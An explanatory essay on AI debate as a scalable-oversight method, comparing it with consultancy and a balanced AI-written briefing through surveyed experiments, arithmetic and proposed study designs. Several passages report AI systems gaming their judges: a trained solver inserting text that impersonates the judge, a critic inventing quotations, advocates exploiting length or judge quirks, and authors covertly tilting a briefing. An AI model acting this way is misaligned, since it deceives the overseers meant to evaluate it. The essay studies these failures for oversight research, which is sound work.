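# Comparing AI debate with a balanced AI-written briefing

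## What AI debate is and what it has been compared with

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, who is a person or a weaker AI model, decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

Developers train AI models partly by having people compare a model's answers and then training the model toward the ones they prefer. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fails when the raters cannot tell a correct answer from one that only sounds correct, because training then rewards sounding correct. Researchers call the search for a remedy scalable oversight. Debate is one candidate, because a judge who could not have found the flaw in an expert's answer may still recognise it after a second expert, who has an incentive to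 look for flaws, points it out.

In the 2018 version, both systems see the question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then picks a winner, and one side's win is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge needs no prior knowledge of passports. The scheme rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which is a claim about human judges as well as machines.

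Later experiments usually fix more of the details. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran three-round debates between language models. The researchers assigned one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one. In each round, the two debaters wrote at the same time, having read only the earlier rounds. The questions were about a science-fiction story that only the debaters could read, but they could quote from it to the judge, and a software tool marked the genuine quotations. The researchers withheld the story from the judge to simulate the gap between a capable AI and its supervisor. Human judges picked the correct answer 88% of the time.

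That figure means little without another to set beside it, and the choice of the other figure decides what the experiment can show.

### One question in four conditions

Suppose a city council is considering a rush-hour charge for driving into the centre, and a judge must say whether the council should adopt it. The judge reads different material in each condition.

| Condition | What the judge reads |
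|---|---|
| Unaided judgment | "Should the city charge drivers who enter the centre at rush hour?" |
| Consultancy | The question and one case: "Yes. With fewer cars on the road the buses will run faster, and the charge will pay for more of them." Other judges get only the case against. |
| Debate | The question, both cases and the replies. One AI argues that the buses will run faster. Its opponent objects that hospital cleaners start work before the first bus and would have to pay. The first AI suggests a discount for low earners, and the opponent answers that the council's draft contains none. |
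| Balanced briefing | The question and one text: "Fewer cars would let the buses run faster. Hospital cleaners who start before the first bus would have to pay, and the council's draft contains no discount for low earners. Supporters give more weight to quicker journeys for the many, opponents to the burden on the few." |

Consultancy is a comparison condition in which one AI argues for one assigned answer. That answer is typically wrong in half the cases. A balanced briefing is one text by one author that sets out the evidence and the strongest case for each answer without recommending any. In this invented example the briefing and the debate contain the same facts, but real ones might not. An opponent found the missing discount because it was looking for a weakness, and a lone author might have overlooked it.

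### The usual comparisons

The simplest comparison is with judges who get no help. Khan and colleagues call this the naive judge, who sees only the question and the two possible answers. Human judges in this condition were right 60% of the time and AI judges 48%. The condition controls for what judges already know or can guess. With AI judges, it also guards against contamination, the possibility that the story was in a model's training data. It does not control for the many things besides the contest that come with a debate. Judges who had read quotations from the story did better than judges who had read none of it, but almost any procedure that passed quotations along would probably have produced that result.

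In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to a wider range of problems. They called it direct question answering, in which the judge, always an AI model in their study, answers without help from a stronger model. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. On the tasks based on an article, they tested direct answering both with and without giving the judge the article. Every judge except the weakest did better with a debate between two stronger models than when answering without the article. All the judges, including the weakest, did better when answering with the article than with the debate.

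Results were mixed on tasks with no hidden article, such as mathematics, logic and general knowledge. One judge model gained from debate, another showed no significant difference, and the weakest did better answering alone, as did a judge that was the same model as the debaters. Direct answering is hard to beat on these tasks because the judge already has all the material, so debate can help only by improving the reasoning. But a judge answering directly sees no arguments, so any gain from debate could come from having two opposed advocates or from reading one competent explanation.

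Other researchers use the judge's own prior belief as the baseline, asking for an answer before the debate and again afterwards. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) does this, following a similar approach by Rahman and colleagues (2025). Comparing each judge's two answers removes the effect of differences in knowledge between people and lets researchers count how many judges moved toward the truth and how many moved away. But a judge may also change their answer because they reconsidered the question or learned new facts, and might have done the same after reading an encyclopaedia entry.

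Consultancy comes closest to matching the experience of a debate, because the judge spends time with an expert and reads an argument. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Their judge could question a single consultant, who had an even chance of defending the right answer. They doubled the consultant's length limits so that each round held as much argument as a round of debate. Khan and colleagues likewise capped both debate and consultancy transcripts at 900 words. Consultancy therefore controls for the amount of argument, and roughly for the presence of a knowledgeable party. It also resembles ordinary use of an AI system, in which one person decides whether to accept one model's answer, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes.

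Judges have mostly been more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Michael and colleagues found 84% accuracy for debate and 74% for consultancy when humans argued, but no difference when GPT-4 did. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, human judges were 88% accurate with debate and 78% with consultancy, while AI judges were 76% and 54% accurate. Kenton and colleagues found that debate outperformed consultancy on all their tasks.

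### Why consultancy is a weak rival

A little arithmetic shows how much the design of consultancy costs the judge. Let *a* be the share of sessions in which the judge accepts the consultant's answer when it is right, and *b* the share in which the judge accepts it when it is wrong. Each case makes up half of the sessions, so

accuracy = ½*a* + ½(1 − *b*) = ½ + ½(*a* − *b*).

A judge who believes everything has *a* = *b* = 1 and scores 50%, no better than a coin. Judges do lean that way. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that an off-the-shelf GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the consultant 72% of the time. At that rate of agreement its accuracy could not have exceeded 78%, even if it had never once rejected a correct answer. (They retrained the judge for this reason.)

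Outside the experiment, a judge who simply believed the consultant model would often be right. Kenton and colleagues found that the answer the model would have chosen for itself was correct on 84% of the questions that came without an article, so this judge would score 84% on them. If a coin toss decides which side the model argues, the same judge scores 50%. Debate avoids this problem because one debater always argues for the correct answer. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is a weak baseline to beat because the consultant has an even chance of arguing for the wrong answer.

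In debate, unlike consultancy, the judge sees both sides and the two sides argue against each other. Either difference could explain a win for debate. Kenton's explanation, given to a reporter for Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, was that "the judge gets to see both sides of the argument in a debate" and so should be better informed. That is a reason to expect a balanced briefing to beat consultancy too. The errors that Michael and colleagues traced in their human consultancies also support this expectation, since 52% of them arose because the consultant kept relevant evidence from the judge, and any honest second source might have supplied it. Arnesen and colleagues found that double consultancy, which gives the judge separate cases for both answers from advocates who never see each other's arguments, closed most of debate's lead.

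In fairness to consultancy, Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst case, to represent an AI that human ratings have taught to mislead, and a consultant who lies half the time suits that purpose. The even split also gives researchers as many sessions with a wrong AI as with a right one, which makes both easy to study. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, accept this advantage but note that the split cannot be used to test the worry that people who know an AI is usually right will defer to it when it is wrong.

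Some researchers have therefore turned to open consultancy, in which the AI defends an answer of its own choosing. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) compared open consultancy with a form of debate in which a critic could endorse or dispute a stronger model's solution to a coding or logic problem. Debate improved the weaker judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings, and a single critique did as well as a full exchange with rebuttals. The June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics and reported gains in five of eight pairings. Open consultancy removes the forced lying, but its judge still hears only from the system that proposed the answer.

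### Two advocates or one balanced text

None of these comparisons can show whether a judge gains anything from two opposed advocates that one balanced text would not give. Including a group of judges who read a balanced briefing can help to answer this. They see the case for each answer, as debate judges do, and nobody has assigned them a misleading guide. Both groups should have the same facts and time. If the briefing readers then do as well as the debate judges, the contest was unnecessary. If they do worse, something about having two opposed authors helped.

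Debate could plausibly do better or worse than a briefing. A debater has a motive to find the weak point in the opposing case, which a briefing's writer may lack. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, and less accurate as consultants did, which suggests that an opposing case limits how far persuasion can mislead a judge. Their finding leaves open whether the opponent must reply or need only be present. But debate also gives the wrong answer a capable advocate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two AI models work together instead of competing. When the models disagreed, they looked for the specific point that caused the disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer. On expert-level questions, judges who followed these exchanges were right 62.1% of the time,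 against 49.2% for standard debate. This suggests that the adversarial element can do harm, but it doesn't show how debate compares with a briefing, because models that reach agreement give the judge an answer and a balanced briefing does not.

The comparison matters most for questions of value and policy. When questions have an answer key, a study can show which condition produced more correct answers even if its comparison group was badly chosen. Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at the Oxford Internet Institute, pointed out to Quanta Magazine that the early debate experiments all used questions with clearly right or wrong answers. The road charge question has no such answer. Missing information is only part of the difficulty. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, expect people and cultures to keep disagreeing about which actions are good even after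 ideal reflection with all the relevant knowledge.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) held debates and consultancies on 145 moral dilemmas and contested opinions. They acknowledged that they could not compute the judge's accuracy, and instead measured how often each debater won. Win rates measure persuasiveness, but a judge can be persuaded into a worse opinion as well as a better one.

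Suppose 60% of judges favour the road charge after reading the debate about it, compared with 45% of those who read nothing. Nobody can look up which group judged better, and the debate may have shifted opinion only by telling judges that the buses would run faster. If 60% of judges who read a briefing with the same facts also favour the charge, the facts are probably enough to explain the shift. If only 45% do, the exchange between the advocates moved people in a way that the facts alone did not, and the researcher has to find out whether it improved their reasoning or just swayed them.

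## Separating the parts of debate that could help a judge

A judge who reads the debate about the road charge gets several kinds of help at once. They learn facts about buses and hospital cleaners. They read a case for each answer and can compare the two. They see each advocate reply to its opponent, and they know both are trying to win. Some versions also let the judge ask questions. Any of these could improve the verdict, but only some require a debate.

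### Six parts and seven conditions

The parts that an experiment might try to separate are these:

- More information. The judge learns something that bears on the question, such as the absence of a discount from the council's draft.
- Arguments for both sides. Each answer gets an advocate, so the verdict no longer depends on which answer happened to have one.
- Both sides visible together. The same judge reads both cases before deciding and can compare them.
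- Rebuttal. An advocate reads the opposing case and replies to it, which may expose an error that the judge would have missed.
- Separate authors with opposed goals. Each author gains only if the other loses, and so has a reason to look for facts that the other would leave out.
- Questions. The judge can ask about whatever remains unclear.

The conditions in the table introduce these parts gradually. The last column gives the condition with which to compare each one.

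| Condition | What changes | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgment | The judge has only the question | |
| Consultancy | Adds information, in the form of one side's case | Unaided judgment |
| Double consultancy | Adds the other side's case, on the same page | Consultancy |
| Balanced briefing | Replaces the two advocates with one author who defends neither answer | Double consultancy |
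| Debate without rebuttal | Tells each advocate that it has an opponent to beat | Double consultancy |
| Full debate | Adds rebuttal | Debate without rebuttal |
| Debate with questions | Adds the judge's questions | Full debate |

Most of these pairs differ in only one part, but moving from consultancy to double consultancy adds two, because the judge reads the missing case and can also compare it with the first. A researcher can separate these effects without recruiting anyone else. If some consultancy judges read the case for the charge and others read the case against it, the researcher can average their verdicts in pairs, one from each side. Each average draws on both cases, although nobody has read both. Arnesen and colleagues call this ensembled consultancy.

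Double consultancy and debate without rebuttal can produce almost identical texts, because in both, two advocates write without reading each other's arguments. But a debater knows that someone is arguing the other side, and may answer an objection before anyone raises it. With off-the-shelf models, this difference may amount to a sentence in the prompt, but training can make it much larger.

Comparing full debate with debate without rebuttal isolates the effect of rebuttal only if the transcripts are equally long. One way to match the lengths is to give the advocates in the version without rebuttal a second turn too, in which each extends its own case without seeing the other's.

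The balanced briefing is hard to place in the sequence. If its author writes the two cases one after the other, it differs from double consultancy only in authorship. Most authors, though, will arrange the material by issue and put the point about the cleaners directly after the point about the buses, as a contrastive explanation does when it sets out why one answer might be right rather than the other. This arrangement partly serves as a rebuttal.

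Compared with full debate, a briefing changes the number of authors, their goals, the presence of replies and usually the layout. A researcher who has only these two groups can say which did better, but not why. The intermediate conditions split the difference into steps:

debate − briefing = (full debate − debate without rebuttal) + (debate without rebuttal − double consultancy) + (double consultancy − briefing).

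Suppose judges are right 70% of the time with both the debate and the briefing. All three terms might be zero, in which case the briefing is the better choice because it costs less to produce. Or rebuttal might add five percentage points while the advocates' slanted choice of facts takes five away. Then the best procedure might be one that neither group tried, such as a briefing whose author must answer a critic before the judge reads it.

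### How far two cases get without an exchange

Arnesen and colleagues were the first to separate the parts of debate in this way. They used 433 difficult reading-comprehension questions about short stories. For each question, one side defended the correct answer and the other defended the wrong answer that annotators had marked as the best distractor. As in Khan and colleagues' experiments, the judge saw only the parts of the story that the advocates quoted.

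The advocates were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The researchers fine-tuned it on transcripts from earlier experiments and then trained it to persuade the judge. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had fine-tuned on human verdicts so that its stated confidence would match how often it was right. In each debate, both debaters wrote an opening without seeing the other's, and then each wrote a second speech after reading both openings.

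Their single consultant also spoke twice, using the second speech to add support for the first, and the judge could not ask questions. For ensembled consultancy, the researchers averaged the judge's confidence over two separate sessions, one for each answer. For double consultancy, they showed the judge both consultants' speeches at once.

An invented example shows why averaging helps. Suppose the judge is 80% sure of the correct answer after hearing the consultant who defends it, and 70% sure of the wrong answer after hearing the other consultant. In single consultancy, this judge is right once and wrong once, so its accuracy is 50%. But 70% confidence in the wrong answer is 30% confidence in the correct one, and the average of 80% and 30% is 55%, so the ensembled verdict is correct. Both consultants persuade the judge, but the one with good evidence persuades it slightly more, and averaging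 takes that difference into account.

The researchers also split the questions by difficulty. They let an early version of the debate model choose which answer to defend, and counted a question as easier if the model chose correctly, which it did 66% of the time.

| Condition | All questions | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
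| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate beat single consultancy by nine points. Taking both cases into account added four points (72 − 68), and letting the judge see both cases together added another three (75 − 72). So seven of the nine points came without any exchange between the sides, and only two (77 − 75) came from everything else that distinguishes a debate from two unconnected cases.

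A further test suggests that the replies contributed little even to those two points. Arnesen and colleagues trained separate models for one-turn debates, in which neither debater can reply to the other, and the judge was as accurate as with two turns. They suggest that either the debaters were not meaningfully refuting each other or the judge gained nothing from reading the refutations.

One of their transcripts makes the first explanation easy to believe. The debate is about why a family in a story is travelling. One debater says the family are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and the other says they hope to make money. In the second round, each accuses the other of misinterpreting a character's words, in almost the same phrasing, and then largely repeats its opening, so a judge learns little from that round.

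Debate led single consultancy by 9.0 points on both the easier and the harder questions. Double consultancy closed 8.7 points of that gap on the easier questions but only 5.3 on the harder ones. Whatever debate adds beyond presenting two separate cases therefore seems to show up mainly on harder questions, which are the ones scalable oversight is meant for. I would not rely much on this, since there were only about 147 harder questions and the remaining 3.7-point gap corresponds to five or six of them.

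These results make a balanced briefing a serious alternative to debate, because a briefing also shows the judge both cases together. They do not show that a briefing would reach 75%. In double consultancy, an advocate wrote each case to be persuasive, and a briefing author with no answer to defend might quote less of the story or choose less telling passages.

### Experiments that add or remove replies

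Other studies of two assigned debaters also found that extra rounds did little for the judge. Khan and colleagues found no benefit from three rounds over one. Kenton and colleagues later cut their 2024 debates from three turns to one and saw no significant change in accuracy. They also found no significant difference between having the debaters write at the same time and having them write one after the other, although writing second lets a debater answer the first speech immediately.

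Kenton and colleagues prompted their models to debate but did not train them to, and they note that trained models might learn to use the later rounds better.

In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a single critique did as well as a full exchange, which is further evidence for the same conclusion. On the three model pairings where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict with and without the later rounds 94% to 99% of the time.

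The critic in this design reads the solution before writing its first message, so that message is already a reply. It produced all of the gain, and a second round of replies added nothing. The experiment is therefore not further evidence that replies are useless.

They also replaced the critic with a second independent consultant, to check whether debate was winning only because it used more computation. On the programming problems, the second consultant did not close the gap with debate. This appears to conflict with Arnesen and colleagues, whose second consultant closed most of it. The tasks may explain the difference. Arnesen and colleagues' judge could not read the story and needed quotations, which any advocate can supply, while the judge of the programming problems already had the program and needed someone who had read it to point to the line that fails. But the researchers ran this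 check on only two pairings, and in one of them debate had not helped, so there was no gap to close.

Elasky and colleagues also found that a reply can make a judge less careful. In one of the pairings where debate did not help, they reviewed the judge's correct verdicts. The judge had worked through the problem itself in 82% of those reached with consultancy but only 31% of those reached with debate, where it mostly summarised what the critic had said. The critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, so the judge had little to gain by relying on it.

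Letting judges ask questions has improved accuracy even less than rebuttals have. Khan and colleagues let some of their human judges comment and ask questions after each round, and these judges were exactly as accurate as those who only read the transcript. This surprised the researchers, because questions let a judge steer the debate toward whatever they are unsure about. The researchers reviewed the wrong verdicts and found that the most common cause was a weak argument from the debater with the correct answer, usually because it had chosen poor quotations. Elasky and colleagues dropped judge questions after preliminary runs showed no significant effect on accuracy.

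The largest recent study with human judges cannot show which part of debate helped. Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading to 57.6% afterwards with debate, but changed little with consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%. Because the debate group started ten points lower, the difference in final accuracy, about nine points, is a fairer measure of debate's advantage than the size of the gain. But the debate judges had a second case, an opponent and replies, while only the consultancy judges could ask questions. No group read both cases without an exchange, so the nine points may or may not have the same cause as most of the nine in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment.

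All of these experiments used questions with correct answers. Michael and colleagues warn that debate might have different properties on political and ethical questions, and note that their judges had no strong opinion at the start. The results described here don't settle whether replies would matter more or less for the road charge than for a short story. They could matter more, because a judge who already favours the charge may skim the case against it but notice a rebuttal of the case in favour. They could matter less if such a judge sides with whichever debater they agreed with from the start.

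### Contest in training and contest on the page

Debate can affect the models that write the texts as well as the judge who reads them. A model trained with rewards for beating an opponent may learn to write differently, and its texts may help a judge even when no opponent appears in them. To measure the effect on the judge, an experiment should vary what the judge reads while using the same models. Measuring the effect of training requires models that were trained differently but write in the same format.

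Arnesen and colleagues found clear signs of the second effect. Training the debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by about four points, although the judge did not change and nobody rewarded the debaters for being right. This gain is twice the gap between debate and double consultancy. The debaters' speeches contained 96% more quoted words after this training than before.

Consultants trained to persuade the same judge also became more persuasive, but the judge did not become more accurate. The consultants used fewer quotations as training went on, though this trend was barely significant. By the end, 98% of what they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first. The researchers then showed the speeches to an untrained GPT-4o judge. Debaters who did well with the original judge also did well with the new one (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation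 was only 0.51, which suggests they had partly learned to exploit the original judge's peculiarities.

The last two points between double consultancy and debate could come from the models' training or from the chance to reply. The same model produced all three forms of consultancy and had trained alone, while the debate model had trained against an opponent. The one-turn debates help to separate these explanations, because their model had also trained against an opponent but the judge read no replies. They did as well as the two-turn debates. If the two points are real, they therefore probably come from the training, as Arnesen and colleagues also suggest.

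One reason for caution is that an earlier write-up of the project by NYU's Alignment Research Group reported that judge accuracy rose with debater skill, but that baselines without debate's distinctive features showed the same effect. In the final paper, the trend for two-turn consultancy had disappeared. One-turn consultancy still showed a positive trend, but it was not statistically significant.

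*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. Reward hacking means learning to exploit a judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well. The researchers trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and was rewarded when the judge accepted it. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward rose as the solver's fell.

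Without a critic, the solver learned to insert text that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained such text by the time training was 30% complete. The judge accepted more and more answers while fewer of them were correct. With a critic, the judge could tell correct from incorrect solutions for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained with an answer key, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two. The more useful result is probably that accuracy stayed near its peak, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

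Two of the alternatives they tried help separate the parts of debate. Showing the judge two solutions side by side, with no critic, led to reward hacking even faster than the baseline did. In preliminary runs, a fixed critic that did not learn along with the solver was no better than no critic. So giving the judge two texts to compare was not enough during training.

Rebuttal made no difference with the ordinary judge, but it helped when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic had learned to bluff this weaker judge by inventing quotations from the solution, and rebuttal let the solver respond. This is the best evidence so far that an exchange can help, and it comes from a test in which the judge probably could not solve the problems itself.

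Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate as a training method, reached a different conclusion about the critic in 2026. They generated many solutions, critiques and rebuttals for each question and selected those that did best with the judge, to imitate training with less compute. They measured whether the selected solution was correct, not whether the judge's verdict was.

Adding a critic generally led to more correct solutions. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs. The gains on the first two tasks were larger than those from giving the solver a comparable amount of extra text to think in, so length alone does not explain them. Selecting critiques for persuasiveness made almost no difference, and a critic that only followed a prompt was good enough.

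The two studies may disagree because training optimizes a model harder than selection does. Selection can only pick from what a model already writes, while training can teach it a trick that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge. Arcadia Alignment acknowledge this limit of selection, and their main results come from only 28 questions. Where the two studies conflict, I would put more weight on the training study, although its finding about fixed critics is preliminary.

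Training against an opponent can teach a model to exploit the judge. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit in their training runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was swayed by length. They had to limit critiques to 150 words or fewer, and they think models trained through debate will exploit the judge by default without some such restriction.

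An experiment that compares debate with a briefing using off-the-shelf models measures only the effect on the reader. If the briefing does as well as the debate, that is a good reason to give people the briefing, but not to drop the opponent from training. The experiment also doesn't test a briefing written by a model that was trained against a critic.

### Which arms to run

With a small budget, I would run three arms: full debate, double consultancy and a balanced briefing. The same model should write all three. Each advocate in double consultancy should get as many turns as a debater, so that the judge reads equally developed cases. Asking every judge for an answer before they read anything would let us estimate unaided judgment without a fourth group.

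The difference between debate and double consultancy measures what the contest adds for the reader, including the effects of replies and of telling each advocate it has an opponent. The difference between double consultancy and the briefing measures the effect of replacing two advocates with one neutral author. If there is only enough money for two arms, debate and the briefing are the ones to keep, though comparing them can show only which to use, not why it works better.

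Ordinary consultancy is the arm to leave out, since another demonstration that one side's case is not enough would add little.

A large budget allows for the whole sequence, and I would add the remaining arms in this order:

1. Debate without rebuttal, which separates the effect of replies from the effect of knowing that there is an opponent.
2. Consultancy, with half the judges reading each side. This connects the results to earlier studies and provides ensembled consultancy at no further cost.
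3. A separate unaided group that answers twice and reads nothing in between, to show how much people change their minds simply because somebody asked again.
4. Debate with questions, which comes last because the existing results give the least reason to expect an effect. It may deserve a higher place for questions of value, where judges' concerns vary more.

A team that can train its own models should also vary the training. It should train some advocates alone and others against an opponent, then have each set write both separate cases and full debates. Comparing the four resulting groups would show how much of any advantage comes from the advocates' training and how much from the exchange between them.

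Every extra arm needs its own judges, and the differences between neighbouring conditions may be as small as the two points in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment. Researchers will therefore learn more from three arms with enough judges than from seven with too few. AI judges are cheap enough to run the full sequence first, but their results can only suggest which human comparisons look promising, since Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people but not several of the AI judges.

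## Deciding whether the briefing's author can be trusted

The designs described so far assume that the briefing's author is neutral. Researchers can arrange this in an experiment by checking the text before any judge reads it, but people using AI systems in everyday life often have no such check. The conclusions we can draw from comparing debate with a briefing therefore depend on how much we can trust the briefing's author.

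### Why an untrusted author might need an opponent

Irving and colleagues treat the central claim behind debate, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, as empirical. To make it plausible, they use complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program, H, whose number of steps can grow no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, and they set no limit on the debaters' abilities.

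With one author, H reads a question *q* and a text *x*, and accepts or rejects. This settles the question if some text passes the check when the answer is yes and no text passes when it is no. In symbols, the answer is yes exactly when

∃*x* H(*q*, *x*) = 1.

Problems of this kind, such as sudoku, form the class NP. Filling in the grid may be hard, but checking it is easy, and a dishonest author gains nothing because a wrong grid fails the check.

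Now add an opponent, who reads *x* and replies with *y*. The condition becomes

∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

which means that the first author has a text that survives every possible reply. Each further round adds another step. If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, perfect play lets the judge settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

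An opponent is useful only when the reader cannot rely on the author. Suppose an author claims that there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are really 168. A reader who has only that total must test up to a thousand numbers to check it. With an opponent, the author must also state how many of the primes are below 500. If the author correctly answers 95, that leaves 75 for the upper half, where there are really 73, so the opponent challenges the upper half. The author then has to split that range in two, and so on. After about ten challenges, the two sides disagree about whether one particular number is prime, and the judge checks it. An honest author could simply have told the reader that the answer was 168.

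Irving and colleagues' experiment did not compare debate with help from a single honest helper. The judge was a program trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. Two AI players saw the whole image, claimed different digits and took turns revealing pixels, and one of them was always lying. After six pixels the judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the six were chosen at random. An honest helper choosing all six might well have beaten the debate, in which a liar chose half the pixels, but a dishonest helper could have chosen pixels that made a 4 look like a 9.

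The gap between NP and PSPACE also depends on the judge only being able to read what the single author writes. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a judge with limited time who can ask one untrusted prover random questions can also decide every problem in PSPACE. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* adapts this approach to a person questioning one AI system. In its example, a conference organiser tests a schedule by checking one of its requirements at random. If there are 20 requirements and the schedule breaks any of them, each check has at least a 5% chance of finding a fault, whatever the AI answers. But these checks cover only the listed requirements, so they would miss a discount that nobody thought of.

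### Where the analogy breaks down

Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results as "analogies only". The program H applies the same test correctly every time, but people are prone to belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by their prior beliefs instead of its logic. A debate may also rest on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge does not. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) repeats Irving and Askell's suggestion that debate helps only judges who already have a minimum level of ability. The 2018 proposal had judges vote against any debater caught in a lie. Michael and colleagues relaxed this rule, partly because judges cannot always tell whether a debater has lied.

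The analogy also assumes that both debaters play perfectly. If one is much stronger, it may tell lies that the other cannot refute, and even equally strong debaters can face tasks of unequal difficulty. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) discuss obfuscated arguments, which a dishonest debater can produce with little computation but whose flaws would take an honest opponent an impractical amount of computation to find. They propose a protocol in which, under certain stability assumptions, the honest side needs about as much computation as its opponent. This protocol guarantees honesty only on average across questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol in which following the rules honestly is each debater's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the opponent does. It also proves a lower limit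 on how many human judgments any protocol needs to find a flawed claim if it can only query those judgments from outside, and shows that the new protocol matches that limit.

Formal results of this kind usually treat the human's judgments as the definition of what is correct, which is a large assumption for a question like the road charge. A check can settle whether the number at the end of the debate about primes is prime, but not whether quicker journeys matter more than the burden on hospital cleaners. Irving and colleagues expect debate to work when considerations combine by a simple operation like addition, but they are unsure about other cases. They also ask whether arguments can move people away from mistaken moral sentiments. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* excludes statements without a definite truth value from its model.

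The argument for an opponent is therefore strongest for the factual parts of a policy question, such as what the council's draft contains. Even there, an opponent does not remove every slant. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that debaters who lead a judge to the correct verdict can still choose which true claims to present and how to frame them.

### Three versions of the briefing

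Comparing debate with an honest briefing tests it against the best that a single author can offer. This is a demanding test, because most debate experiments assign one debater to argue for the wrong answer. (In the 2018 proposal, both debaters choose their answers and may choose the same one.) But it is a poor test of whether debate protects against a dishonest AI, because it assumes that the briefing's author is honest. Jiang and colleagues' disagreement resolution has the same limitation, because it relies on honest models.

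Researchers can vary the author's honesty in three ways, and each supports a different conclusion.

| Author | How to produce the briefing | If debate does better | If the briefing does at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Researchers check the text and correct any slant | Debate adds something that even a trustworthy single author does not provide | A briefing is enough where someone can vouch for the author. The result says nothing about an untrusted one |
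| Of unknown honesty | An AI model writes from ordinary instructions and nobody corrects the text | Debate is the safer choice with this model, though the reason may be poor writing and not slant | A briefing can replace debate for this model and these topics, until the model changes |
| Deliberately tilted | Researchers secretly instruct the model to favour one answer while appearing balanced | Two advocates protect judges from a hidden preference that a lone author could have exploited | Judges saw through the slant, or the slant was too weak to test them |

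The version in which the author's honesty is unknown is closest to ordinary use, but its result is the hardest to explain unless the study also includes an honest briefing for comparison. A researcher who wants more control can mix honest and slanted briefings in known proportions and tell judges that they may receive either.

A tilted briefing can favour one answer by leaving out a fact, but then its readers will not have the same information as the debate judges, and adding the fact to make the groups comparable would remove the tilt. For the road charge, researchers should write two briefings tilted in opposite directions. The difference between their readers' verdicts then shows how far a hidden preference can move readers, even though nobody knows the right answer.

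### How much tilt a briefing can afford

Let *h* be the judges' accuracy after an honest briefing, *s* their accuracy after a tilted one and *d* their accuracy after a debate. If a share *p* of briefings are tilted, average accuracy with briefings is (1 − *p*)*h* + *ps*. When *h* is greater than *s*, this beats debate if

*p* < (*h* − *d*) / (*h* − *s*).

As an invented example, suppose judges are right 80% of the time after an honest briefing, 45% after a tilted one and 72% after a debate. Honest briefings then beat debate by 8 percentage points and tilting a briefing lowers accuracy by 35, so briefings are better on average if fewer than 8/35, or about 23%, of them are tilted. If judges do better after a debate than after an honest briefing, debate is better even when no briefings are tilted. Briefings are always better if even the tilted ones leave judges more accurate than a debate does.

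The break-even point depends heavily on the gap between *h* and *d*, which is likely to be small. Lowering *h* from 80% to 75% cuts the break-even point to 10%.

The break-even point also depends on which answer the tilted texts favour. The 45% figure assumes they favour the wrong one. If half of them favoured the right answer, and judges were right 90% of the time after reading those, *s* would rise to 67.5% and the break-even point to 64%. The rule also counts every error equally, so an author who tilts only on the few questions where most is at stake could do serious harm at a rate well below the break-even point.

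Debates can go wrong too. Suppose the advocate for the right answer is much weaker than the opponent in one debate out of five, and judges are right only 55% of the time in those debates. Average accuracy with debate then falls to 68.6%, and the briefing can have a tilt rate of up to 33% and still match it.

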